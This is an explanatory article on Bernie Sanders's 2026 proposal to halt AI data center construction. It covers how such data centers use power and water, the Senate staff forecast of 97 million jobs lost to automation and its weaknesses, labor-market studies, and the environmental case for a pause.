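# Bernie Sanders's warning of an AI "tsunami" and his call for a data center moratorium

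## What an AI data center is and how a pause on building would act on AI

On 20 February 2026, Sen. Bernie Sanders told an audience at Stanford University that Congress and the American people were "very unprepared for the tsunami that is coming" from artificial intelligence (AI). He renewed his call for a national moratorium (a legal halt) on expanding AI data centers. Gambino reported in *‘Slow this thing down’* for the Guardian that the moratorium was meant to "slow down the revolution and protect workers" while policymakers catch up. Rep. Ro Khanna, who shared the stage, agreed with much of the warning but did not back the moratorium.

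Sanders is an independent from Vermont and a senior member of the Senate Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee. He became a national figure in December 2010, when he spoke on the Senate floor for more than eight and a half hours to protest a tax deal, which later passed. According to *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026), he is due to return as the committee's chair in January 2027, which will give him the power to hold hearings.

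Khanna is a Democrat whose Silicon Valley district includes Santa Clara, Sunnyvale, Cupertino and Milpitas (San José Spotlight, 2026). He won a sixth term in November 2026 and had about 71 percent of the vote when news organizations called the race, according to IANS's *Outspoken critic of Trump's tariffs on India, Ro Khanna wins sixth term* (2026).

### Inside the building

An AI data center is a building or campus of computers that companies use to train or run AI models. The United States has over 5,000 data centers of all kinds, and many do ordinary work such as hosting websites, email and video. AI data centers differ from these mainly in their chips. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Cloud Computing* (2026), a general data center relies on central processing units (CPUs), which suit routine tasks done in sequence. An AI data center may need tens of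 thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips, which carry out huge numbers of calculations in parallel. An advanced GPU can draw up to 1,000 watts, about four times as much as a typical data center CPU.

Operators mount the chips in servers and stack the servers in racks, which are cabinets a little over two meters tall. They pack the racks tightly because chips exchange data faster when they are close together. One standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. A rack in a data center that doesn't run AI commonly draws about 10 kilowatts.

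Almost all of that electricity turns into heat, and fans and air conditioning cannot remove it fast enough at such densities. Modern AI sites therefore run liquid coolant through metal plates on the chips. The coolant passes its heat to a loop of water, and equipment outside the building releases that heat into the air. Some sites do this with cooling towers, which evaporate water. Others blow air over refrigerator coils and can reuse much more of their water, so two data centers of the same size may draw quite different amounts of water from the local supply.

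The share of electricity that goes to computing varies among data centers. Servers use roughly 40 percent of a data center's electricity, storage and network equipment about 10 percent, and cooling another 38 to 40 percent, according to a 2024 industry report cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026). AI sites seem to use a smaller share for overhead such as cooling. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the largest ones through satellite images and permits, estimates that 96 of them have a combined capacity of 19.6 gigawatts, of which 15.1 gigawatts, or about 77 percent, is for computing equipment. Published sizes sometimes cover only the computing equipment and sometimes the whole site, so a comparison between two data centers can be off by a fifth or more even when both figures are correct.

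Most data center developers buy electricity from the local utility. Some sign a contract with a particular power plant, which feeds the grid while the data center draws from the grid. Others build or buy a plant that supplies the site directly, which the industry calls "behind the meter". *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026) cites an analysis in which a quarter of planned data center capacity was to be supplied by such plants, though only about 2 percent of that announced power was operating by mid-2026. Data centers also typically keep backup generators, often diesel, for grid outages.

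Connecting to the grid can be the slowest part of a data center project. Power plants and transmission lines typically take several years longer to build than data centers, and some utilities reportedly must add equipment before they can accept new data centers. This is one reason developers use gas turbines on their own land.

### Training a model and running it

AI companies use these buildings for two main kinds of work. The first is training, in which a model learns patterns from very large amounts of data. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts a recent training run for a leading language model at around 100 septillion calculations, a one followed by 26 zeros. Companies spread the work over many thousands of GPUs, which run continuously for weeks or months. Training the final version of Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took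 as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. Developing a model takes even more energy than this, since companies use many times more computing on experiments and abandoned models than on the final run.

A trained model runs each time a user sends it a request, a process engineers call inference. A chatbot reply takes roughly 100 trillion calculations. On Ostrovsky's figures, a single training run takes about as much calculation as a trillion replies. ChatGPT alone had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026, and a thousand replies to each of them would match that total. AI agents, which work through longer tasks such as writing software, use substantially more calculation per request.

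It is hard to say how AI computing power divides between training and inference, and companies rarely publish the breakdown. Brookings, a Washington research institution, mentions high-end estimates that inference takes as much as 80 to 90 percent. The split matters less for a moratorium because the same site can do both jobs, so a law that stops a data center from being built stops whatever training and inference its owner had planned for it.

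The computing power available for all this work is usually called "compute". Developers care about it because the performance of certain models, including language models, tends to improve with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), more training data and more compute. Researchers call these relationships scaling laws.

### From megawatts to households

People in the industry describe a data center's size by how much electricity it can draw at one moment, in megawatts (MW). One megawatt is a million watts, and 1,000 megawatts make a gigawatt. Power is a useful measure because the supply limits how many chips a site can run. Congressional bills from 2026 also use it, defining the data centers they cover by thresholds that range from 20 to 100 MW.

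Megawatts measure a rate, so turning them into a yearly amount of electricity means multiplying by time. Take a site that draws 100 MW without interruption:

- 100 MW × 8,760 hours in a year = 876,000 megawatt-hours
- An average U.S. household uses 10,566 kilowatt-hours a year, or about 10.57 megawatt-hours
- 876,000 ÷ 10.57 = about 83,000 households

This household average comes from the Congressional Research Service, which rounds the answer to 80,000. *How much electricity does an American home use?*, from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal agency for energy statistics, gives a slightly higher average of 10,791 kilowatt-hours for 2022. Using that average gives about 81,000, so the choice of household figure hardly matters.

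The assumption that the site always runs at full capacity matters more. Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60 to 80 percent of capacity because of idle time and maintenance, so the same 100 MW site would use as much electricity as 50,000 to 66,000 households. Claims based on a data center's maximum capacity are therefore best read as upper limits. For example, the San José Spotlight repeated an NPR figure of 100,000 households for a typical AI data center. That matches a site of about 120 MW running at full capacity, or a considerably larger one at average use.

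The biggest sites are now about ten times the size of the one in the example. Epoch AI lists an Amazon campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves the AI company Anthropic, as the largest by power, with 1,037 MW for computing equipment. The site with the most compute is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which has 946 MW but the equivalent of 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, compared with about 818,000 in New Carlisle. That is roughly one and a half times as much compute per megawatt. Owners install different chips, and newer chips generally do more work for the same electricity, so megawatts are a useful but rough guide to what a data center can contribute to AI.

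### How a halt on building is supposed to slow AI

Sanders said in December 2025 that a moratorium would "give democracy a chance to catch up", WCBM reported, and he has used that phrase to explain his reasoning since. A halt in construction would lead to a better-prepared Congress only through several steps.

A moratorium would stop developers from starting new AI data centers and, depending on how Congress wrote the law, might also stop them from enlarging existing ones. Computers already in operation would keep running. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so the halt would remove capacity that companies had expected to switch on over the next months and years.

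Fewer new data centers should mean less new compute, since advanced chips need a place with enough electricity and cooling. Since mid-2024, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months, and the record for computing capacity has doubled about every seven. A halt on building would be meant to interrupt that growth.

Less new compute should slow both training and deployment. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used to train leading models grows about fivefold a year. A developer without new sites would have to postpone its next large training run or take chips away from other work. Deployment would slow because serving more customers also takes chips, and a company short of them must limit how many people use its models or how much work each model does. Sanders's argument about jobs depends heavily on deployment, because even a very capable model would replace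 few workers if nobody had the capacity to run it at scale.

Slower AI development would give Congress more time to legislate before the effects arrive. Under the version Sanders proposed in March 2026, the halt would last until national safeguards were in place. The Congressional Research Service describes using data centers "to pace AI development" as one of Congress's options.

Some supporters of a moratorium need only the beginning of this sequence. A town worried about its water or power lines gets what it wants if the data center isn't built, whatever happens to AI elsewhere. Sanders endorsed local concerns about land, water and electricity costs in *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, a statement from three days after the Stanford event. He gave job losses and the fear that AI could escape human control as further reasons for a moratorium. Addressing those wider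 concerns depends on the whole sequence.

### Construction pauses, training pauses, bans and payment rules

Much of the debate since 2025 has mixed up four kinds of measure, partly because the same politicians support more than one of them.

At Stanford, Sanders asked for a pause on data center construction. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) gives the usual definition of such a moratorium, a temporary legal pause on the construction, approval or expansion of data centers. Because the pause regulates buildings, a company that already owns large data centers could go on training more powerful models in them, unless something else in the law prevented it. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill to Pause AI Data Center Construction* reported that Sanders announced a bill of this kind in March 2026 and that Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New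 York planned to introduce a companion bill, which is the same bill introduced in the other chamber of Congress.

A pause on training advanced models would restrict what developers do with their computers, while construction and the use of existing models could continue. The best-known proposal is a 2023 open letter in which more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists called on AI laboratories to stop training the most powerful systems for at least six months. If the laboratories refused, the signatories wanted governments to "institute a moratorium". Because both proposals are called moratoriums, they are easy to confuse. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders cited the letter in support of its construction bill in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The signatories had asked for a pause on training, though a construction halt might serve a similar end.

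A ban on a kind of AI prohibits companies from producing it anywhere, on any hardware. In September 2026 Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, which generally means AI that would exceed the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines it more broadly, to include systems that match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The bill also contains a training pause. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, this pause on advanced AI development would last until a federal regulator had established safety rules.

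Rules on who pays for power are meant to protect ratepayers, the households and businesses that pay a utility for electricity, but they leave companies free to build and train as much as they can afford. The GRID Act, for example, which Republican Sen. Josh Hawley and Democratic Sen. Richard Blumenthal introduced in February 2026, would require data centers to have their own source of power. The White House has preferred voluntary promises. In March 2026, officials brought technology leaders to Washington to commit to paying for the electricity they use, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Khanna also favors making the companies pay. Hawley has since called for a moratorium too, so we can't infer a politician's position on a pause from their support for a payment rule.

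State and local governments, as well as Congress, can act on these questions. They control most of the land use decisions and permits that a data center needs, and some states have written their own AI rules. This leads to recurring disputes over preemption, in which federal law overrides state or local law on the same matter. In December 2025, the same month Sanders first called for the moratorium, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that aimed to preempt state regulation of AI.

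## October 2025: a Senate staff report forecasts nearly 100 million lost jobs

On 6 October 2025, before he called for a moratorium, Sanders released *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025), a report by the minority staff of the Senate's health and labor committee (HELP). He is the committee's ranking member, the most senior senator on the minority side. The staff forecast that AI and automation could replace 97 million American jobs within ten years, about 60 percent of the roughly 160 million jobs on US payrolls. Sanders's figure of "nearly 100 million" lost jobs comes from this report.

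### How the staff reached 97 million

The staff started with O*NET, a database sponsored by the Labor Department that breaks occupations into tasks. They found 15,638 detailed tasks for 774 occupations, after leaving out some military and creative jobs. O*NET classifies 11,905 of these tasks as core and the other 3,733 as supplemental.

They then asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to rate how far technology could automate each task in the next ten years. The possible ratings were no automation, automation with a human in the loop, partial automation and full automation. The question covered automated machines, such as a robot that cooks fries, as well as language models, such as a chatbot that answers email.

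The staff then combined the ratings into a single automation score for each occupation, giving core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones. For example, suppose an occupation has ten core tasks and five supplemental ones, and the model rates six core tasks and one supplemental task as fully automatable and the rest as not automatable at all. The score is (6 × 2 + 1) ÷ (10 × 2 + 5) = 13 ÷ 25, or 52 percent.

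Finally, the staff converted each score into a percentage of workers displaced, multiplied that by the number of people in the occupation in 2023, and added up the results. They mention the conversion only in passing, give no formula, and don't say how much a partly automated task counted. So nobody outside the committee can reproduce the 97 million figure or work out how far it would fall under a more cautious conversion.

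The staff published results for the 20 occupations with the largest losses, including these:

| Occupation | Share of the occupation | Jobs replaced over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Fast food and counter workers | 89% | 3,310,372 |
| Customer service representatives | 83% | 2,462,167 |
| Hand laborers and freight movers | 81% | 2,441,400 |
| Registered nurses | 40% | 1,309,563 |
| Heavy truck drivers | 47% | 1,031,940 |
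| Accountants and auditors | 64% | 992,214 |
| Software developers | 54% | 920,265 |

The Hill's *Almost 100M jobs could be lost to AI, automation* pointed out that 15 of the 20 occupations would lose more than half their workers. Together, the 20 add up to about 32 million jobs, a third of the total. Many involve physical work, such as stocking shelves, cleaning buildings and moving freight, so much of the forecast depends on robots becoming cheap and capable, as well as on the AI models that run in data centers.

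The staff acknowledged the uncertainty, writing that "no one knows exactly what will happen", that the analysis had "all the inherent limitations of ChatGPT", and that it described one possible future in which corporations push ahead aggressively. Some of these caveats were missing from the publicity. *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, says "AI could replace up to 97 million jobs in 10 years". That wording leaves out the non-AI machinery, and "up to" suggests the top of a range, although the staff had calculated only one number.

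### Why exposure is not the same as job loss

A language model is practical for part of this work because it can apply the same question to thousands of tasks much faster than human reviewers can. The staff adapted their approach from a 2024 *Science* paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, which estimated job exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could perform or affect. Exposure is a reasonable guide to where AI might change people's work.

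But GPT-4.1's ratings are based on patterns in its training text, which includes a great deal of human speculation about automation. That text can't show what a kitchen robot will cost in 2032 or how many restaurants will buy one. The staff don't report checking the ratings against those of experts, repeating the exercise with different wording, or testing whether the method would have predicted past job losses. The 97 million figure is best understood as a chatbot's ratings of tasks multiplied by real employment figures, and a number as exact as 3,310,372 makes the forecast look more certain than it is.

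Even a perfect exposure score would not be enough to predict job losses, which also depend on cost and adoption. An employer saves money only if the machine costs less than the worker, including installation, supervision and mistakes. Adoption takes time. A Census Bureau survey found that 25.0 percent of US business establishments used AI and another 28.2 percent expected to within six months, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. A business counts as an adopter even if it uses AI only for some of its marketing, so adoption does not mean it is close to replacing staff.

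Demand may matter more than either. If AI makes an audit cheaper, more companies may pay for one, and the accounting firm may keep its staff. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) separates this firm-wide productivity effect from changes in the tasks left for each type of worker. An exposure score partly captures the tasks but not the productivity effect.

AI can also create new tasks, such as checking its output, but these may not make up for the losses. The staff cite researchers at MIT and Boston University who found that automation removed more work than it created between 1987 and 2016. That finding is a good reason to take the risk seriously, but it doesn't show how many jobs would be lost when AI takes over a given set of tasks.

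The staff's method counts 1.3 million nursing jobs as replaced whether or not hospitals would employ fewer nurses. Even if software really could do 40 percent of a nurse's tasks, mostly paperwork and scheduling, a hospital might keep the same number of nurses and give patients more of their time.

### Ten million jobs a year against 208,000 layoffs

By comparison, Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs from May 2023 through October 2026 that companies attributed to AI.

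- 97 million jobs ÷ 10 years = 9.7 million a year, or about 810,000 a month
- 208,000 layoffs ÷ 42 months = about 5,000 a month
- 810,000 ÷ 5,000 = about 160

For the forecast to come true, jobs would have to disappear about 160 times as fast as companies have been announcing AI layoffs. That pace equals about half of all current layoffs, since US employers laid off 1.6 million people for all reasons in September 2026.

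Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, Sanders's partner on the moratorium bill, has used a figure of 54,000 AI layoffs in 2025, close to the Goldman average of about 59,000 a year. Her figure is far more defensible than the staff forecast, which implies about 180 times as many lost jobs in an average year.

None of this disproves the forecast, which runs to 2035 and doesn't require equal losses each year. The layoff count is also a poor measure of AI's effect on employment and could overstate or understate it.

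The count of announced layoffs misses jobs that disappear without an announcement. As Lichtenberg noted, it leaves out hiring freezes, vacancies that companies never advertise, and teams that shrink as people leave. Goldman's model, which is meant to include such effects, put the net loss in AI-affected industries at about 11,000 jobs a month as of June 2026. That is roughly double the rate of announced layoffs, but the staff's forecast would require a rate over 70 times Goldman's estimate.

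The count may also include layoffs that AI didn't cause. Companies may blame AI because investors prefer that explanation to overhiring or weak sales. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has called AI a scapegoat and argued that before December 2025 it wasn't good enough to do the jobs companies were cutting. Other companies may be cutting jobs to pay for AI. Andy Challenger, whose outplacement firm tracks layoff announcements, told CBS News in April 2026 that the money for those roles was going to AI whether or not AI was doing the work, as Lichtenberg reported. His firm's monthly count of AI-related cuts fell from a record 38,579 in May 2026 to 1,265 in October. AI's real effect on employment seems unlikely to have fallen by 97 percent in five months, so part of that drop probably reflects how companies explain their decisions.

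The staff's corporate examples have a similar weakness. They list layoffs at Amazon, Walmart, UnitedHealth and other companies beside those companies' statements about AI, but don't show that AI caused the layoffs. UnitedHealth, for instance, told investors that AI would direct over half of its calls "to the best resource", which describes routing calls, not necessarily answering them. The report's opening summary omits the phrase "to the best resource".

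Some of the examples are stronger. Amazon's chief executive told employees that he expected AI to shrink the company's corporate workforce over the next few years. A JPMorgan Chase executive expected operations staff to fall by about 10 percent over five years while the business grew by more than 25 percent. These statements are good evidence that large employers plan to do more with fewer people, but ordinary turnover could cover JPMorgan's drop of about 2 percent a year without layoffs.

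### What labor market studies have found

The national figures show little sign of mass displacement. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, and new claims for unemployment benefits were near record lows earlier that month. But the unemployment rate is less reassuring than it looks, because people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. According to Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, employers cut a net 6,000 jobs, and unemployment fell because about 178,000 people left the labor force.

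Economists have tried to isolate AI's part in this by comparing jobs with different levels of exposure to it. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the most exposed occupations should have shrunk as a share of employment. A team at the Budget Lab at Yale found that the mix of occupations across the economy stayed broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, according to their Brookings article *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. The lab's update of 14 October 2026 still found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). This is strong evidence against a large effect so far, but a study of the whole economy could easily miss a serious problem in one small group.

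Young workers may be that group. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider, to follow individual workers by age and occupation. Employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell 16 percent relative to less exposed ones, even after the researchers adjusted for shocks to particular firms. Employment of experienced workers remained stable.

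The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* extends the records to June 2026 and puts the gap at 19 percent. Employment among these young people was that much lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment among young people in less exposed occupations. The gap came mainly from companies hiring fewer young people, so a count of layoffs would miss most of it. It was concentrated in occupations where people use AI mostly to replace tasks, while employment was flat or rising where AI mostly assisted workers.

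The authors found no economy-wide displacement, and they describe their results as early indicators, not proof that AI caused the gap. The gap persists when they exclude technology firms or adjust for exposure to higher interest rates, but it shrinks when they adjust for education. It is also larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. Some of the divergence began before generative AI, as *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) reports.

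In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026. A jump would have been expected if AI were keeping graduates out of work altogether, because a new class was entering the job market and more employers were using AI than ever before. Fairlie and Wu used the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, to compare graduates aged 22 to 25 with the same age group of graduates in the previous four summers, with older graduates, and with young people who had no degree. The result held when they added graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking for one.

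These results are compatible with the ADP study. Someone who trained as a programmer and took a job in a shop has left an exposed occupation but isn't unemployed. That person may still be worse off, so AI could have harmed graduates even if their unemployment rate is normal. The job market for new graduates was already difficult, with unemployment at 5.6 percent in early 2026, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute.

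AI could also affect pay, but studies conflict on this. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, measuring exposure by what people actually did with Anthropic's Claude rather than by theoretical estimates. They found a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth in the most exposed occupations after 2023 and no detectable effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with the adjustment coming through jobs rather than base pay. Edlich and Slok combined workers of all ages in each occupation, which could hide a fall in junior hiring but doesn't explain the disagreement over wages.

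Research from other countries is also mixed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a national study in Denmark found no discernible relationship between AI and overall employment, while a British study found that firms highly exposed to AI had slowed hiring, especially for junior positions.

Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, reported a much larger estimate from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two groups that study the workforce. The groups estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had followed its 2005–2019 trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The groups acknowledged that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The 1.5 million figure is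 therefore a rough upper estimate of AI's effect on these jobs so far, and it is under 2 percent of the 97 million lost jobs forecast in the Senate report.

The evidence as a whole fits a slowdown in hiring for junior jobs that AI can largely do, and AI is a plausible cause of some of the slowdown. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* is more cautious, calling the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature. The gap in the ADP data has widened since the first version of the ADP study in August 2025, which makes it harder to dismiss as temporary, but its cause is still disputed.

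### Forecasts from industry, and the replies

Sanders often points out that the people building AI have made predictions as dramatic as his own. He relies most on one from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. The staff also quote Jim Farley of Ford, who predicted that AI could eliminate "literally half" of US white-collar jobs within a decade, and Elon Musk, who said that "probably none of us will have a job".

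These quotations show that Sanders didn't invent the fear, but they aren't independent evidence for the 97 million, because they are executives' judgments and the executives gave no method that anyone could check. The staff also conflate exposure with loss when they cite research. They write that Goldman Sachs predicted the worldwide "loss" of 300 million full-time jobs to automation, but Goldman's 2023 article made the much weaker claim that AI could *expose* the equivalent of 300 million jobs to automation.

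Other industry leaders disagree with Amodei. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has called talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense", and Sam Altman of OpenAI has said he expected more displacement by now than has happened. All three have a commercial interest in AI, since Amodei and Altman sell models and Huang sells the chips that run them. Amodei has since described a gentler possibility. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him as saying that if AI takes over 90 percent of a job, "everyone does the 10%" that remains. The deadline for his original prediction is May 2030, so unemployment of 4.0 percent in late 2026 is evidence against it but not conclusive.

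Economists who expect serious disruption tend to give much lower estimates than the Senate staff. Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could displace up to 9 percent of workers, or about 15 million people, over a decade if it eventually raises productivity by 15 percent. The McKinsey Global Institute projected that 6 million to 16 million US workers may need to change occupations by 2035. Many of these people would presumably find other work, so even these totals aren't estimates of permanent job losses.

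Briggs's more worrying finding, from decades of data, is that routine jobs such as clerks and machine operators held their share of employment while the economy grew, then lost it in recessions. In 25 occupations that earlier technologies disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4 percent over five years for each point that national unemployment rose, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*. If AI follows the same pattern, low layoffs in 2026 may reflect the state of the economy more than the effects of AI, and the real test will come in the next recession. This is probably the best argument for preparing before the damage shows up in the statistics, and it doesn't depend on the forecast of 97 million lost jobs.

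The labor economist Guy Berger is fairly confident that AI won't cause persistent mass unemployment. In *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026* (Berger, 2026), he questions forecasts that combine very rapid growth with mass joblessness, because somebody has to buy the extra output. But he expects significant disruption over years and probably decades, with falling wages and costly career changes for some workers. On that view, there could be a great deal of hardship even if the national unemployment rate is low.

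### What the staff wanted Congress to do

The staff report's remedies mainly address who gains from automation. The best known is a 32-hour workweek with no loss in pay, which would give workers some of the benefit of higher productivity as free time. If AI lets employees do 40 hours of work in 32, their employer would have to shorten their week at the same salary instead of cutting a fifth of the staff.

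Other proposals would give workers a share of ownership and control. Large companies would have to transfer at least 20 percent of their stock to workers over ten years, and workers would choose at least 45 percent of the board. Anyone who lost a job to AI would receive substantial severance in company shares, whose value would depend on how well the company did.

The robot tax would be an excise tax on AI and automation technology, and the revenue would go to affected workers. The staff don't propose a rate or define "robot", and a definition would be difficult to write when the technology might be a feature in ordinary office software. They also want to end tax breaks that let companies write off equipment faster than it wears out, which they say would raise around $1.5 trillion over ten years. Their other proposals include stronger unions, a minimum wage of at least $17 an hour, guaranteed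 pensions and better unemployment insurance.

One of the less prominent proposals would make job losses from automation easier to measure. The WARN Act requires employers to give notice of large layoffs. The staff would extend it to smaller layoffs and require companies to report when automation was the reason. Companies could still misstate their reasons, and the notices would not cover hiring freezes, but researchers would have better evidence than press releases and earnings calls.

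The case for or against most of these policies would be the same if AI displaced 15 million workers instead of 97 million. They also leave companies free to develop AI and build data centers as fast as they like. Sanders called for a halt to data center construction two months later, and his March 2026 bill made protection against job displacement one of the conditions for lifting it.

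## December 2025: environmental groups ask for a pause, and the evidence on power bills, water and emissions

Food & Water Watch, a national environmental group, called for a full national moratorium on data center construction in October 2025, the same month Sanders released the staff report on jobs. It was "likely" the first national organization to do so, according to its *230+ Groups Call for National Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2025). On 8 December the group sent Congress a letter signed by more than 230 national, state and local organizations, and Sanders took up the demand later that month.

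Food & Water Watch's letter *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* (2025) asked Congress to halt the approval and construction of new data centers "until adequate regulations can be enacted". It didn't describe those regulations, set a minimum size, or exempt data centers unrelated to AI, so the halt would have covered even a small building that hosts websites. According to Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026), a second letter in June 2026, from more than 520 organizations, asked for a halt only to new "hyperscale" data centers, the industry's word for the largest sites.

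The December letter gave five grounds:

- **Electricity:** if data centers tripled in five years, they would use as much as about 30 million households.
- **Water:** cooling them would take as much water as 18.5 million households use.
- **Climate:** fossil fuels supply 56 percent of data centers' electricity.
- **Bills:** electricity rates rose 21.3 percent from 2021 to 2024, "driven largely by the rapid build-out of data centers".
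- **Jobs:** the letter repeated Amodei's forecast about entry-level white-collar jobs, without naming him.

Greenpeace USA, Friends of the Earth, Physicians for Social Responsibility and Our Revolution signed the call for a pause, as did many local groups that had fought pipelines or power plants, but more centrist environmental organizations did not. Mitch Jones of Food & Water Watch said that groups with ties to affected communities were the most willing to join because they preferred one national campaign to many local fights.

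Democrats in Congress showed little enthusiasm for a moratorium. Sen. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, said the groups should ask for more renewable energy instead. "We're growing, so we need more energy sources," she told Davidson (2025), in *Lawmakers oppose greens' call for data center moratorium*. Sen. Ed Markey of Massachusetts, a longtime climate campaigner, praised the groups' work but did not endorse a construction halt, and Sen. Ron Wyden of Oregon said he wasn't ready to endorse one. When Davidson wrote, two days after the letter, no member of Congress had publicly called for a complete moratorium.

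The day after the letter, Democratic Reps. Greg Landsman of Ohio and Don Beyer of Virginia proposed a much smaller step. They introduced a bill that would require the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees wholesale power markets, to recommend ways to protect households near data centers from rate increases. Davidson thought a moratorium was highly unlikely to become law under Trump. Jones hoped the campaign would broaden the debate in Congress, and he predicted that support would spread from progressives to the rest of the Democratic Party and across the political spectrum.

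### How much electricity data centers use

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centers of all kinds used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity worldwide in 2025, 17 percent more than in 2024. That is an average draw of about 55,000 megawatts (MW). Electricity use at AI-focused data centers grew by 50 percent in the same year.

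In April 2026 the IEA projected that data centers would use 950 TWh of electricity in 2030, or around 3 percent of world demand. In November it raised the figure to roughly 1,000 TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Both figures imply that use will about double in five years. The November projection comes from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, which is based on governments' stated plans, so it would change if a large country stopped building data centers.

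The IEA estimated that the United States accounted for about 45 percent of the world's data center electricity use in 2024, the largest share of any country. If that share held in 2025, US data centers used about 220 TWh, a little over 5 percent of the electricity sold in the country.

Even that share matters politically because utilities plan around growth, and US electricity demand had been nearly flat for years. Data centers accounted for around half of the country's demand growth in 2025, according to Energy Connects' *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says*. The EIA expects growth through 2027 to be concentrated in Texas and the mid-Atlantic states, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*.

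Food & Water Watch forecasts that AI data centers could use 300 TWh a year by 2028, enough for over 28 million households. The household conversion is right, since 300 billion kilowatt-hours divided by 10,566 per household is 28.4 million. The forecast is less certain because the group relied on an expected rise of "up to threefold" between 2023 and 2028, and the letter left out "up to".

Politicians on the other side have exaggerated too. In July 2026 Trump said the AI industry needs more energy than the whole country produces. *Data centers need a lot of energy* (Jacobson, 2026) compared this claim with several federal and independent projections, which put data centers at 9 to 25 percent of US demand at various dates between 2028 and 2050.

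The forecasts vary widely because no one knows how people will use AI. The electricity needed for a given AI task has been falling by a factor of ten or more each year, according to the IEA, and a simple text query now takes very little. But making a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times more, and these uses are growing quickly. Shortages of chips, turbines and grid connections make the highest near-term forecasts less likely to come true.

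### How a data center changes other people's bills

Most households pay a rate that state regulators have approved. The utility adds up what it needs to collect in a year to cover fuel, wages, taxes, depreciation of its equipment, and a permitted profit on its investments. It then divides the total among classes of customers, such as households and large industrial users. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the division usually depends on how much energy each class uses, how much it draws when demand is highest, and how many customers it has.

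Many of these costs are fixed. A power line costs the same whether it runs half full or nearly full, so a new customer can make electricity cheaper for everyone by sharing the cost. It can also make electricity more expensive if the utility has to build for it. Take an invented utility with $1 billion a year in fixed costs and 10 million megawatt-hours of sales, and add a data center that buys 1 million megawatt-hours, or about 115 MW running without interruption:

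- Before the data center: $1 billion ÷ 10 million = $100 per megawatt-hour
- With the data center, using spare capacity: $1 billion ÷ 11 million = about $91
- With the data center, plus $200 million a year for new lines and plants: $1.2 billion ÷ 11 million = about $109

The break-even point is $100 million a year in new costs. If regulators make the data center pay the full $200 million, other customers pay no more than before. Their bills therefore depend heavily on both spare capacity and how regulators divide the costs.

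Another risk is that a utility builds lines and plants for a customer that never arrives or closes after a few years, leaving the remaining customers to pay for them. Regulators have responded with special rates for very large users, which may include minimum monthly payments, long contracts and exit fees. Beer and colleagues counted at least 38 such rates introduced since 2018, 30 of them in 2025 and 2026.

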